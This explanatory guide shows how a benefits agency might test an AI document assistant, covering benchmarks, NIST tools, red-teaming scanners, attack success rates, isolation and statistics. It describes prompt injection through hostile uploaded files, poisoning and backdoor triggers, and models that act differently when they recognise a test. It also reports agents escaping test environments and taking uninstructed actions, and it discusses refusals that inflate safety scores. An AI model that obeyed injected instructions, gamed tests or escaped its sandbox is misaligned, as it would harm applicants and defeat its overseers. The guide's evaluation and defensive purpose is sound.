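The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs and tried each task five times. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

Their case for repeated runs doesn't depend on that trend. Suppose the agency tries two versions of the assistant five times on each of 1,000 applications, and each version makes 90 false reports in the 5,000 runs, or 1.8%. Version A fails all five times on the same 18 applications, while version B fails once on each of 90 applications, a difference that a single run would not reveal. The agency can inspect A's 18 files and may find that they all contain combined photographs, in which case it can send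 such applications to a caseworker. B's failures have no such pattern, but the agency could catch many of them by running every application twice and checking the disagreements.

Researchers at Princeton University found that errors in a benchmark's answer key distort measures of reliability more than measures of accuracy. If the key is wrong, a system that is confident and correct looks overconfident. They recommend that evaluators say whether a person will check the system's work, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for a system that acts alone.

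In a second comment, *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil-society organisations argue that the draft gives too little guidance on testing for discrimination. They want evaluators in high-stakes fields to test for both disparate treatment (different outputs for cases that are identical except for a trait such as race) and disparate impact (worse outcomes for one group even under the same rule). The agency needs both tests because the assistant could treat two names identically and still fail more often on foreign birth certificates.

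NFHA drew its lessons from its own test of whether language models steer homebuyers of different races towards different houses. Checking by hand, its staff found fabricated content and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. They also found that the supplier of an automated grader may withdraw it, which breaks the test. The letter gives no figures from the study, so these are useful warnings but not evidence of how common the problems are.

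The signatories also want NIST to develop benchmarks for fields such as housing, lending and healthcare. They want it to recommend monitoring after deployment and steps to take when a test reveals harm. Some of their requests are for requirements, which a voluntary guide can't impose. NIST does not seem to have replied publicly to either comment, and it said at the outset that it did not plan to publish the feedback. Explicit guidance on discrimination may be less likely after the White House's 2025 instruction to NIST on diversity, equity and inclusion.

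Two later developments relate to these requests, though neither is a response to them. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a draft, published in August, on combining several kinds of test in one assessment. An organisation chooses test events and tools to suit its own objectives, so an automated benchmark could be one event and a trial with caseworkers another. Work on benchmarks for particular fields has also begun, but in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale released DualChem in October to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry applications.

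### How far to trust an existing benchmark

Before relying on a public benchmark, an evaluator needs to know how it could mislead. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) present BenchRisk, a method adapted from NIST's guide to assessing information-security risks. They examined the documentation of 26 popular benchmarks and collected 57 failure modes, which are ways a benchmark could give users faulty information for a decision. They also listed 196 mitigations.

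Experts estimate a severity between 0 and 1 for each failure mode, and its likelihood starts at 1, the worst case. Risk is severity multiplied by likelihood. A mitigation reduces one or both by a proportion, and the benchmark earns points for the risk removed.

For example, developers may be able to run a benchmark as often as they like and tune their model to it. This failure mode has a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1, so the initial risk is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Restricting on-demand runs cuts the likelihood by 70%, which lowers the risk to 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the benchmark gets 0.56 points for the reduction. Another mitigation that halved the remaining likelihood would lower the risk to 0.12. The points for all failure modes in a dimension become a score from 0 (none of the known risk is mitigated) to 100 (all of it is mitigated).

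BenchRisk has five dimensions. Correctness is about bias in the results, consistency about random variation, comprehensiveness about coverage of the stated task, and intelligibility about whether users understand the results. Longevity is about whether the benchmark stays reliable over time. The table gives the scores for six well-known benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
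|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Safety of answers | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI, private version | Reasoning puzzles | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
| ARC-AGI, public version | Reasoning puzzles | 9 | 69 | 44 | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 | 49 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 |
| MMLU | Academic and professional knowledge | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 |

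All 26 benchmarks had significant risk in at least one dimension. Longevity was the weakest, with 24 scoring 28 or less. McGregor and colleagues say this is mainly because academic authors publish their data, which lets others replicate the work but also lets developers train on it. Comprehensiveness was also weak, as sixteen benchmarks did nothing to mitigate the risk that their task was too broad for any reasonable set of items to cover.

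BenchRisk's scores measure precautions, and nobody has shown that a benchmark scoring 74 misleads its users less often than one scoring 40. When five of the researchers scored BBQ separately, their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.53. A BenchRisk author is also an author of AILuminate, the top-scoring benchmark. BenchRisk's maintainers plan to accept benchmark authors' statements about their precautions without asking for evidence.

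The list of failure modes is more useful to the agency than the ranking, since none of the 26 benchmarks covers benefit applications. The agency can go through the list while designing its own test set and ask, for example, whether the assistant's developers can run the final test as often as they like.

### Choices in building a test set

Public items are cheap, and outsiders can check the answers and compare results across models. Private items are less likely to end up in a model's training data, but a wrong answer may go unnoticed for years because few people see the key. A reasonable compromise is to publish the labelling rules and a few sample items while keeping the rest private. The agency can't publish its real applications in any case.

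Real cases include problems that occur in actual use, such as a thumb covering the corner of a lease. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of the validity of language-model benchmarks, recommends using a representative dataset, and a random sample of last year's applications comes close to one. However, real cases need a reliable answer key. The agency can't simply use its old letters as the key, because that would count caseworkers' needless requests as correct.

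Synthetic cases have known answers, expose no real person and can cover situations too rare to appear in a sample, but they tend to be too tidy. If a language model writes them, they may favour or penalise particular models, which is hard to detect without an experiment. McGregor and colleagues suggest comparing the model that wrote the cases with models that did not, and dropping the cases if the comparison shows an unfair advantage.

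Fixed answers, such as marking each of five required documents as present or missing, don't need an automated grader and so avoid its errors. But they can narrow the test. The International Network warns that automated scoring tempts evaluators to measure what a machine can score instead of what they want to know. A caseworker, for example, also needs a clear explanation of why a document doesn't count, which these marks can't test.

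The last choice is whether to test the bare model or the whole system. Testing the bare model is cheaper and helps locate faults. Suppose the complete assistant makes false reports in 18 of 1,000 applications, but the model makes only four of the same mistakes when testers give it an accurate typed copy of every document. The other 14 probably come from the software that reads the photographs or finds the passages. But only a test of the whole system can support the agency's claim, because that is what caseworkers will use.

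The computers that run a test can affect its result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that, in internal experiments on benchmarks for programming agents, infrastructure configuration alone could shift scores by more than the few percentage points that often separate the leading models. The assistant is simpler than a programming agent, so the effect may be smaller, but the agency should still test the assistant on the configuration it plans to deploy.

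### Leaked items and NIST's blind tests

A test item has leaked if the model or its developers had access to it before the test. Suppose 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 items were in a model's training data. If the model answers 95% of those correctly but only 80% of the other 700, its overall score is 84.5%. The 80% is a better estimate of how it would do on new questions, but an evaluator who sees only the overall score can't tell that items leaked.

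Test items can leak when developers collect them from the web by accident or train on them deliberately. A model may also look up the answers online during the test, or find a solution file left in the test environment. The International Network recommends cutting off internet access where the test doesn't need it and isolating the environment carefully. Isolation can fail, too. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

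Private items can also leak during testing, because each time the agency tests a model on a supplier's servers, it sends the supplier the questions. The contract should bar the supplier from keeping the questions or training on them, and the agency should never send the answer key.

NIST (2026) responded to leaks by launching the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme, in July. Data providers submit a task and an original dataset that others can't access, and model providers submit models. NIST runs the models on the hidden data and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty, so all models are tested on the same items and scored the same way. The programme began with three tests, on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in video, and results from a single model. NIST plans to expand it in four phases and eventually cover hundreds of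 tasks, datasets and fields.

Blind data largely prevents a model from scoring well with memorised answers, but it doesn't make a test relevant. A model that finds events in video well may still misread payslips. NIST's *FAQs* on the programme warn that results on the current tasks should not be expected to resemble results on new data and tasks. The reference answers for hidden items can also be wrong, and developers who submit many versions of a model could still learn something from each published score. A test of a supplier's model would not cover the benefits agency's search software and access rules.

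The benefits agency could offer AITE a dataset of its own, but it should first ask about security. NIST promises to protect submissions as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material, but the road map lists sufficient security for such data as a feature of the finished programme, so it may not be in place yet. Using invented applications would avoid this problem, but they would be somewhat less realistic.

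### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when its input suggests that it is being tested. The cue could be a name such as "Test Applicant 4", an unusually tidy file or a request with no apparent purpose. Blind data doesn't solve this, because a model can recognise the style of a test without having seen its items.

The International Network's July 2026 guide lists a model's recognition that it is being tested among the common issues evaluators are likely to face. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can search that text for remarks about a test. The network advises reporting any such remarks with the results and discussing how they affect validity. Finding none is weaker evidence, because a model may react to a cue without mentioning it. How to measure unspoken recognition is still an open research question.

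The danger that a model will recognise a test is probably greatest in tests of security and privacy, where it could follow its rules more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Recognising a test is less likely to help it read a blurred payslip. The phrases that the agency plants in invented records for its privacy test could be a cue. "CANARY-7731" would be easy to search for but would also look like a test, while an unusual but plausible street address would work as well and be less conspicuous.

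The agency can check for the effect by running the same applications in two versions, one that looks like normal work and one with an obvious test label. If the failure rates differ by more than chance would explain, the cues affect the model's behaviour. If not, the model may have ignored the label or recognised both versions as tests.

### A test set for the document assistant

The agency could divide its test set into six parts. The numbers are invented.

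| Part | Items | What it tests | Subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning set | 500 real applications, five of them for first experiments | Nothing: developers use it to adjust the assistant | None |
| Main set | 1,000 other real applications, drawn at random, five runs each | False reports and missed documents in the whole system | Measure 2.3 |
| Hard cases | 200 real applications with combined photographs, poor scans or foreign documents | Known weak points | Measure 2.3, 2.11 |
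| Matched pairs | 200 pairs of invented applications, identical except for the applicant's name | Disparate treatment | Measure 2.11 |
| Planted records | Invented applicants with traceable details, 3,000 attempts | Disclosure in the wrong file | Measure 2.10 |
| Fresh set | 200 new real applications every quarter | Signs that the main set has leaked or gone out of date | Measure 2.13 |

The main set is larger than the 20–30% that the network suggests as a starting point, because a few hundred applications would give too wide an interval around a failure rate near 2%. Running each application five times doesn't increase the sample size for that interval, which is still 1,000. If the agency has the necessary data and each group of applicants is large enough, it can also use the main set to look for disparate impact by comparing failure rates between groups.

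The hard cases need a separate score. Suppose the assistant fails on 10% of hard cases and 1% of ordinary applications, and hard cases make up 5% of the agency's applications. The overall failure rate is then 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 1%, or 1.45%. A test set with equal numbers of hard and ordinary cases would give 5.5%, and the agency might reject an assistant whose actual failure rate is within its limit.

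If the assistant does much worse on a fresh set than on the main set, the main items may have leaked, or applicants may have started sending different documents. The agency can tell these apart by having clerks make new versions of some old applications, with different names, dates and layouts. If the assistant handles the originals well but fails on the new versions, a leak is more likely.

Preparing the answer key would be the largest job. Two clerks, working independently, have to label each real application from the scans. If each clerk spends 15 minutes per application, the 1,700 applications in the tuning set, main set and hard cases would take 850 hours of clerk time, and each fresh set would take another 100.

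## Running automated safety and security tests

With a test set and an answer key, the benefits agency can start testing its assistant. The test runner takes one of the 1,000 applications in the main set, passes its scanned documents to the assistant and receives a list of missing documents. A scoring program compares this list with the clerks' key and saves the result. The runner repeats this process five times for each application, which gives 5,000 results.

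### From input to record

Most test runners connect to the system they are testing through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. If the tester enters the address of the supplier's API, the run covers only the language model. A run through the assistant's own interface also covers the search software, the standing instructions and the access rules. The two set-ups may differ by a single line, and their reports look much the same.

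Scoring needs at least three outcomes: correct, failed and no valid result. Suppose the assistant makes false reports in 90 of the 5,000 runs, and another 100 runs time out because the supplier's servers are busy. Leaving out the timeouts raises the failure rate only slightly, from 1.80% to 1.84%. But the timeouts may all come from long applications with many photographs, where false reports are most common, so the tester should run those applications again.

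Another team can repeat the test only if the log includes:

- **Model:** the supplier's dated version name, because a general name such as "latest" may point to a different model next month.
- **System:** the versions of the standing instructions, the search software and the software that reads images.
- **Settings:** the temperature, the maximum length of an answer and the number of runs per item.
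- **Test items:** the version of the test set and its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone edits a file.
- **Scorer:** the version of the scoring program or automated grader, with the grader's instructions.
- **Results:** every full answer, the passages that the search software fetched, and all errors and retries.

The second team shouldn't expect identical answers, so it should compare the two runs item by item. The saved answers stay useful even after the supplier withdraws the model. If the clerks find a mistake in the answer key, they can correct it and rescore the saved answers.

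### Dioptra, NIST's test platform

Dioptra is NIST's open-source software for testing AI models. NIST's *Dioptra Overview* describes it as a modular platform made of microservices, small programs that each do one job and communicate with the others. NIST designed it to make tests reproducible and to track large numbers of them.

A team that wants to compare four models under five attacks, with three defences and six attack strengths, has 4 × 5 × 3 × 6 = 360 combinations to run, and numbers this large are normal in this kind of work. NIST calls this a "combinatorial explosion". To make it manageable, Dioptra makes the parts of an experiment interchangeable. A researcher can swap in a different dataset, model, attack or defence and leave the rest alone, as Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation*.

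The attacks come from a 2019 NIST taxonomy. Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022) lists its three categories as evasion, poisoning and oracle attacks. All three apply to the classifier that the agency's assistant uses to sort each uploaded image into a type such as payslip or lease.

- **Evasion** manipulates the input so that the model misbehaves. An applicant might alter a photograph so that the classifier files a worthless page as a payslip and the application looks complete.
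- **Poisoning** alters the training data so that the model learns something false. An insider might mislabel images before the agency retrains the classifier.
- **Oracle attacks**, also called privacy attacks, use a model's answers to work out details of its training data or its internal parameters. Someone might learn that a particular person's medical certificate was among the training images.

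A typical experiment measures the same model with and without an attack, and with and without a defence. Suppose the classifier labels 97% of ordinary test images correctly. The tester applies an evasion attack to the same images, and accuracy falls to 61%. Adding a defence raises accuracy under attack to 84% but lowers accuracy on ordinary images to 95%.

The agency would probably be better off without the defence. If applicants send 225,000 images a year, a loss of two percentage points in accuracy means 4,500 more misfiled images. If attackers send 100 altered images a year, the defence prevents about 23 misfilings. A border agency that expects many forgeries might reach the opposite conclusion from the same accuracy figures. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist quoted by Nextgov, similarly advised users to think about how a security measure fits their own deployment.

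Dioptra spent about two years in a "pre-release" state, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*. The full release on 26 July 2024 added a web interface, user accounts and provenance tracking, which records where each element of an experiment came from. In May 2026 the project's page in the Python software index, NIST's *dioptra platform*, listed version 1.1.0. The listing describes testing by developers who check their own models, by buyers who check a model during acquisition, as the benefits agency would be, and by auditors.

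Dioptra is much better suited to the image classifier than to the language model. NIST's *Why Dioptra* presents the three categories as attacks on predictive AI, meaning systems that assign labels or scores. A language model that writes a list in free text can fail in ways that classification accuracy doesn't measure. Poisoning experiments also require control over the training data, which the agency doesn't have for a commercial model.

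Dioptra may also be unable to test models that run on a supplier's server. Huang wrote in *NIST re-releases Dioptra tool to combat AI security threats* that it worked only with locally hosted models at the time of the 2024 release. That may have changed, and a capable programmer could presumably add a component that sends prompts to the server. But the agency would still have to provide the hostile inputs and the scoring rules, which other free tools include.

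### Four tools for language models

The table compares four open-source tools that many evaluators use for language models. All four can connect to models from several suppliers.

| Tool | Maker | How it works | What its result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | The tester supplies a dataset, a "solver" that controls how the model works on each item, and a scorer | Performance on the chosen items, including tasks of many steps with tools |
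| garak | NVIDIA | "Probes" send hostile prompts and "detectors" search the answers for known kinds of failure | The share of answers to each probe that show the failure |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | A programmer combines targets, "converters" that rewrite prompts, and scorers into an attack, often over several turns of conversation | Whether an attack strategy reaches a stated goal |
| Promptfoo | Promptfoo | The tester describes the application, and the tool generates attacks to match and grades the answers | Pass rates for each type of weakness in the application |

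Inspect would be the natural choice for the agency's main set because it runs whatever items the tester supplies and keeps detailed logs. It can also run an agent inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, which would matter if the assistant became able to take actions. It tests hostile inputs only if the tester adds them.

garak is quicker to start with because its probes are ready-made. The agency could run the same probes every time the supplier releases a new model and look for a sudden change. The probes are general, though, and know nothing of benefit applications. PyRIT and Promptfoo make it easier to aim attacks at the agency's own worst failures. PyRIT gives a skilled red-teamer more control, while Promptfoo needs less programming.

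Some of these tools can use one language model to attack another. NIST's attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), calls this automated model-based red teaming. An attacker model writes an input, a target model answers, and a judge scores the answer. The attacker model then uses the score to write a better input, and the cycle repeats without human help. Some versions run over several turns of conversation, starting with harmless requests.

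An attacker model that refines its inputs using a judge's scores can find failures that a fixed list of prompts would miss, but the result depends heavily on the judge. The attacker model may learn to elicit answers that only look like failures to the judge. It also gets no score for kinds of failure that the judge overlooks, so it is not steered toward them. The agency should therefore read the attacks scored as successful, and a sample of those scored as unsuccessful, before it quotes a success rate.

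### What the tools cover

NIST's taxonomy gives the agency a way to find out which threats a tool leaves out. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI under five headings:

- **Availability:** the attacker stops the system from working, for example with a file that makes the assistant return no list at all. Scanners can test this, but only if they count a missing answer as a failure.
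- **Integrity:** the attacker makes the output wrong. A hidden instruction in an uploaded file might make the assistant report a missing payslip as present. A scanner can test this if it can upload files.
- **Privacy:** the attacker obtains protected information, such as another applicant's diagnosis. Scanners do this well when testers have planted records to search for.
- **Misuse:** the attacker gets the model to produce material that its developer tried to block. The scanners' ready-made tests are probably strongest here, though it matters little for the assistant.
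- **Supply chain:** the attacker tampers with a model before the agency gets it. A hidden trigger phrase might change the model's behaviour, and a scanner would find the phrase only by luck.

Each type of attack also has a code. Indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive inside content that the system retrieves, is NISTAML.015. The code appears under availability, integrity and privacy because attackers can use the same technique for all three goals. An evaluator who files scan results by code should therefore note the goal too. Otherwise, readers might mistake 500 tests of whether a hostile file can change the list for evidence that no hostile file can expose a record.

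The taxonomy leaves out flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy, so a security scan that finds no problems is not evidence for the agency's claim under Measure 2.3.

In November, NIST released a draft of the next edition, by Hamin (2026) and four co-authors, with comments due by 18 December. NIST describes the draft as focused on attacks on agents, and it includes a separate index of these attacks. The change of focus is welcome because the older headings were written largely with chatbots and classifiers in mind. Agents give attackers more options because they can send messages, run code or change records, so an injected instruction can lead directly to an action.

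*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review from the same month, shows how much of this a scanner that only sends prompts cannot test. It sorts attacks on agents into eight classes by the mechanism that determines whether the attack works. The right-hand column of the table is an assessment of what testing each class would take.

| Class of attack | What a test needs |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | Hostile prompts and files, which most scanners can supply |
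| Attacks on tools and the action layer | The agent's real tools, or faithful copies |
| Poisoning of memory or searchable documents | A way to plant material, then check what happens in later sessions |
| Multi-agent attacks | Several agents running together |
| Backdoors and hidden triggers | Knowledge of the trigger, or a lot of luck |
| Attacks on computer-use and coding agents | A sandbox with a browser or a command line |
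| Agent skills and supply chain | Inspection of the code and where it came from |
| Manipulation of goals, tasks and plans | Long tasks, with a score for each step as well as the final answer |

The benefits agency can set some of these aside, since its assistant works alone and can't take actions. Poisoning of searchable documents is a real concern, however, because the assistant answers from files that strangers upload. An applicant who uploads a hostile file is what *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) calls an external adversary, someone who can't interact with the agent directly but can manipulate material that it may retrieve. The survey describes this as the most constrained of its threat models, yet highly realistic.

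The same survey distinguishes injected instructions from injected data. A forged payslip contains no instructions, so a scanner that checks only whether the assistant obeyed a hidden command would miss it. The agency would need to include forged documents in its test set and decide whether the assistant should be responsible for spotting them.

Prompt-based scanners also miss many weaknesses found in ordinary software. According to a government request for information in the Federal Register (2026), agents share some risks with other software, including flaws in authentication (checking who a user is). The agency's assessors should look for these weaknesses during the separate authorisation under SP 800-37.

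### Attack success rate

The attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a scanner tests 100 goals, such as "reveal a diagnosis", with ten attempts at each, and 30 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 3%. If those successes fall under 12 goals, the rate per goal is 12%. Both figures are correct, so a vendor can report the more flattering one.

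The number of attempts matters even more for real attackers, who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The agency's limit for Measure 2.7 allows at most 5 of 1,000 hostile files to change the assistant's list, a success rate of 0.5% per attempt. The table shows what that rate means for an attacker who tries repeatedly, and compares it with a limit ten times stricter.

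| Attempts | At 0.5% per attempt | At 0.05% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% |

If an assistant just meets the agency's limit, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 39%. That figure is uncertain because 5 successes in 1,000 files give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 1.2% for the success rate per attempt. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 70%.

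A stricter limit takes many tests to verify. To keep the chance of a successful attack below 5% over 100 attempts, the agency needs a success rate of no more than about 0.05% per attempt. To show that rate with 95% confidence, it would have to run about 5,800 hostile files without any succeeding. Limiting how many files one person can submit may be an easier way to reduce the same risk.

The agency has to judge how many attempts an attacker could make. A person who has to fill in a new application each time might manage five, but software can manage far more. Lorica (2026), in *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, argues that AI agents have changed the economics of attack because they can try thousands of paths and abandon failures with little effort. He cites a recent intrusion into a company that took less than ten hours to do work estimated to take people two weeks. The agency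 should probably do the calculation for 100 attempts as well as for five.

The formula fails when attempts aren't independent, which is common:

- **Repeats of the same input:** if the assistant always gives the same answer to the same file, sending the file 100 times is no better than sending it once.
- **Unequal techniques:** suppose one technique out of 200 always works and the others never do. The average success rate is 0.5%. An attacker who picks one technique at random and repeats it 100 times still has only a 0.5% chance, while one who tries 100 different techniques has a 50% chance.
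- **Learning:** an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so the true chance may be much higher than the formula gives.
- **Reaction:** if the agency blocks an account after three suspicious files, the attacker may never reach the fourth.

Some techniques may work much more often than others, which is a good reason to examine each success individually. If all five successful files used the same technique, the 0.5% average is almost meaningless, because anyone who knows that technique will succeed nearly every time and everyone else will probably fail. The agency should report the rate for each technique alongside the total.

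Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate weaknesses that attackers with more time, resources or luck could exploit. They add that an evaluation measures a model at one moment, and that a new attack or a more capable model can change the result. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. Each scan report should include the scan's date and a plan for the next scan.

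### Testing the model without its tools

Many faulty scans test only the language model. Suppose the agency sends the supplier's bare model 1,000 requests for another applicant's medical record. The model reveals none because it has no access to the records. When the agency sends the same requests through the complete assistant, three succeed because the search software ignores an access rule for archived files.

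Vassilev and colleagues note that users can sometimes cause this kind of leak just by asking the model for rows of a database, or for text from a document it was only meant to summarise. Hostile test files have to pass through the same image reader and search software as an applicant's upload before they reach the model.

The scorer also has to check more than the model's text. If the agency later allows the assistant to send letters, a hostile file might cause it to send one and then reply that it can't send letters. A scanner that reads only the reply would record a safe refusal, so the test should check the outgoing mail, or the records of any other tool the assistant can use.

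### Counting refusals as safety

A system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Suppose the assistant is given 1,000 hostile files. Five change its list, and it returns a message that it can't process the file for another 400. The reported rate is 0.5%, which meets the agency's limit. But the rate is 0.8% among the 600 lists the assistant produced, and the 400 refusals may also be a failure if an attacker wanted to delay the office's work.

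The greater harm is to ordinary applicants. If the same caution makes the assistant reject 3% of normal applications, caseworkers have to check another 1,500 files by hand each year. The agency can measure how often this happens by testing harmless files that resemble attacks, such as a letter in which a landlord asks the reader to disregard an earlier lease. It should report the refusal rate for these files next to the attack success rate, and count crashes and empty answers separately from both.

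A refusal can also disclose private information. For example, "I can't discuss Ms Ortiz's kidney treatment" reveals a diagnosis. A grader that searches for phrases such as "I can't" would score this response as safe, but the agency's search for planted details would catch it.

### Running tests without isolation

A test can do real damage if it connects to live systems, so any record that a hostile file changes should be a copy, and any letter that an agent sends should go to a dummy mail server. Lorica notes that AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026 and reached outside systems, so evaluators can't assume an agent will stay within a test just because its instructions describe one.

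NIST has since published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate agents, written with the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for tests of highly capable agents that work on long tasks with little human supervision. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

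The document defines a "control incident" as an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take them. Red-team scanners are poorly suited to finding such behaviour because they supply hostile instructions. To look for it, an evaluator has to give the agent ordinary work, preferably with an obstacle, and watch what it does.

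The agency's assistant is far less capable than the agents these practices mainly address, but several of the precautions cost little:

- Give the test system a copy of the document store that contains only invented applicants.
- Issue passwords and access keys that work nowhere else.
- Block all outgoing connections except the one to the model's supplier.
- Set a limit on running time and spending, and name someone who can stop the test.
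- Keep the logs where the system under test can't alter them.

NIST, NSA and CISA also call for checks on the monitors themselves. The agency could try to make a harmless but forbidden connection from inside the test environment and see whether it is blocked and triggers an alert. If neither happens, the testers should fix the problem before they run anything else.

Testing on an isolated copy is less realistic than testing on the live system. The agency's real search index contains millions of passages, and a small copy may return different ones, so a leak that depends on a crowded index might never appear. The agency can reduce this problem by filling the copy with many invented files. It should note any remaining differences in the test record.

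Testers also have to remove the hostile files they plant, because one left in a shared document store can turn up months later in the answer to a real caseworker's question. Deleting the whole copy of the store after each run and building the next one from a clean version is safer than searching for 1,000 files one at a time.

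## Calculating baseline risk from test results

A test run gives the benefits agency a count of failures. To estimate risk, the agency must also estimate how often such failures would reach applicants and how much harm they would do. Chance affects the count, so it needs statistical analysis first, but evaluators often skip this step. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics.

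### Accuracy on the test items and beyond them

NIST published a report on the statistics of benchmarks, AI 800-3, in February 2026. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish two quantities that evaluators often confuse:

- **Benchmark accuracy** is performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark.
- **Generalised accuracy** is performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark.

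The agency needs the second quantity because next year's applications aren't in its test set. The best estimate may be the same for both quantities, but the uncertainty can differ a lot. For example, versions A and B of the assistant each made 90 false reports in 5,000 runs, but A always failed on the same 18 applications, while B failed once on each of 90.

| Version | Failure rate | 95% interval for these 1,000 applications | 95% interval for all similar applications |
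|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8% | No variation between runs | About 1.1% to 2.8% |
| B | 1.8% | About 1.4% to 2.2% | About 1.4% to 2.2% |

Repeated runs show how Version A performs on these applications but add no information about how it would perform on others. Version B fails more or less at random, so the extra runs average out much of the noise. NIST's *New Report*, an online summary of AI 800-3, confirms that more runs per item can narrow the interval for generalised accuracy. It also notes that some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A supplier could therefore truthfully say that its model beat a rival on a benchmark without having good evidence that it would also do better on new questions of the same kind.

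To make the estimate more precise, Keller and colleagues use a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a technique that is established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. A GLMM estimates how capable each language model is and how difficult each question is, then converts the combination into a probability. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), which compared language models on yes/no questions about 200 research papers, contains a compact example of the technique, separate from NIST's own model:

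log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β + γ + r

Here p is the probability of a "yes", and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The number α sets the general level, β depends on the language model, γ on the question and r on the paper. The effects β and γ are "fixed", which means each language model and each question has its own value. The effect r is "random", which means the researchers treated the 200 papers as draws from a larger population and estimated how widely papers vary. "Mixed" refers to this combination of fixed and random effects.

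The agency could replace the language model with the assistant's version, and the paper with the application. If an ordinary application has a 1% chance of a false report, the odds are 1 to 99. A combined photograph with an r of 2.4 would multiply the odds by about 11, to 1 to 9, or a 10% chance. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes a similar random effect for each prompt to account for repeated runs. Without one, an analyst could mistake five runs of one application for five separate applications.

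Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models. They used three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). When the GLMM fitted the data well, it gave about the same generalised accuracy as a plain average, with narrower intervals.

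The GLMM also showed patterns that a total score hides. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly difficult for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. In BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on a logic task that involved judging whether arguments were valid. The models were more consistent on the table problems than on the logic task when they repeated a question, but their results varied more from one question to another. An evaluator would therefore examine the difficult table questions individually, while repeated runs would help more with the logic task.

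A GLMM requires more assumptions than an average, such as how difficulty varies between items, though evaluators can check some of them. The wider class of questions that a "generalised" result describes is partly hypothetical for GPQA-Diamond, because its questions were not drawn at random from all difficult science questions. The agency drew its main set at random from last year's applications, so its generalised result is better supported, as long as next year's applications are similar. For a first estimate from a single run, a plain count is enough.

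### From 20 failures to 200 letters

Human reviewers check the assistant's lists for 1,000 applications against the scans and find a false report in 20 of the lists. Since people judged every case, the count doesn't need correcting for an automated grader's errors. The failure rate is 20 / 1,000, or 2.0%.

The agency can use the Wilson interval to express the uncertainty. With a failure rate p, a sample of n cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends are:

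(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.02 and n = 1,000, the interval is about 1.3% to 3.1%. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 1.1% to 2.9%. The difference is small here, but the simpler formula is unreliable when failures are very rare. With no failures, it gives an interval from zero to zero.

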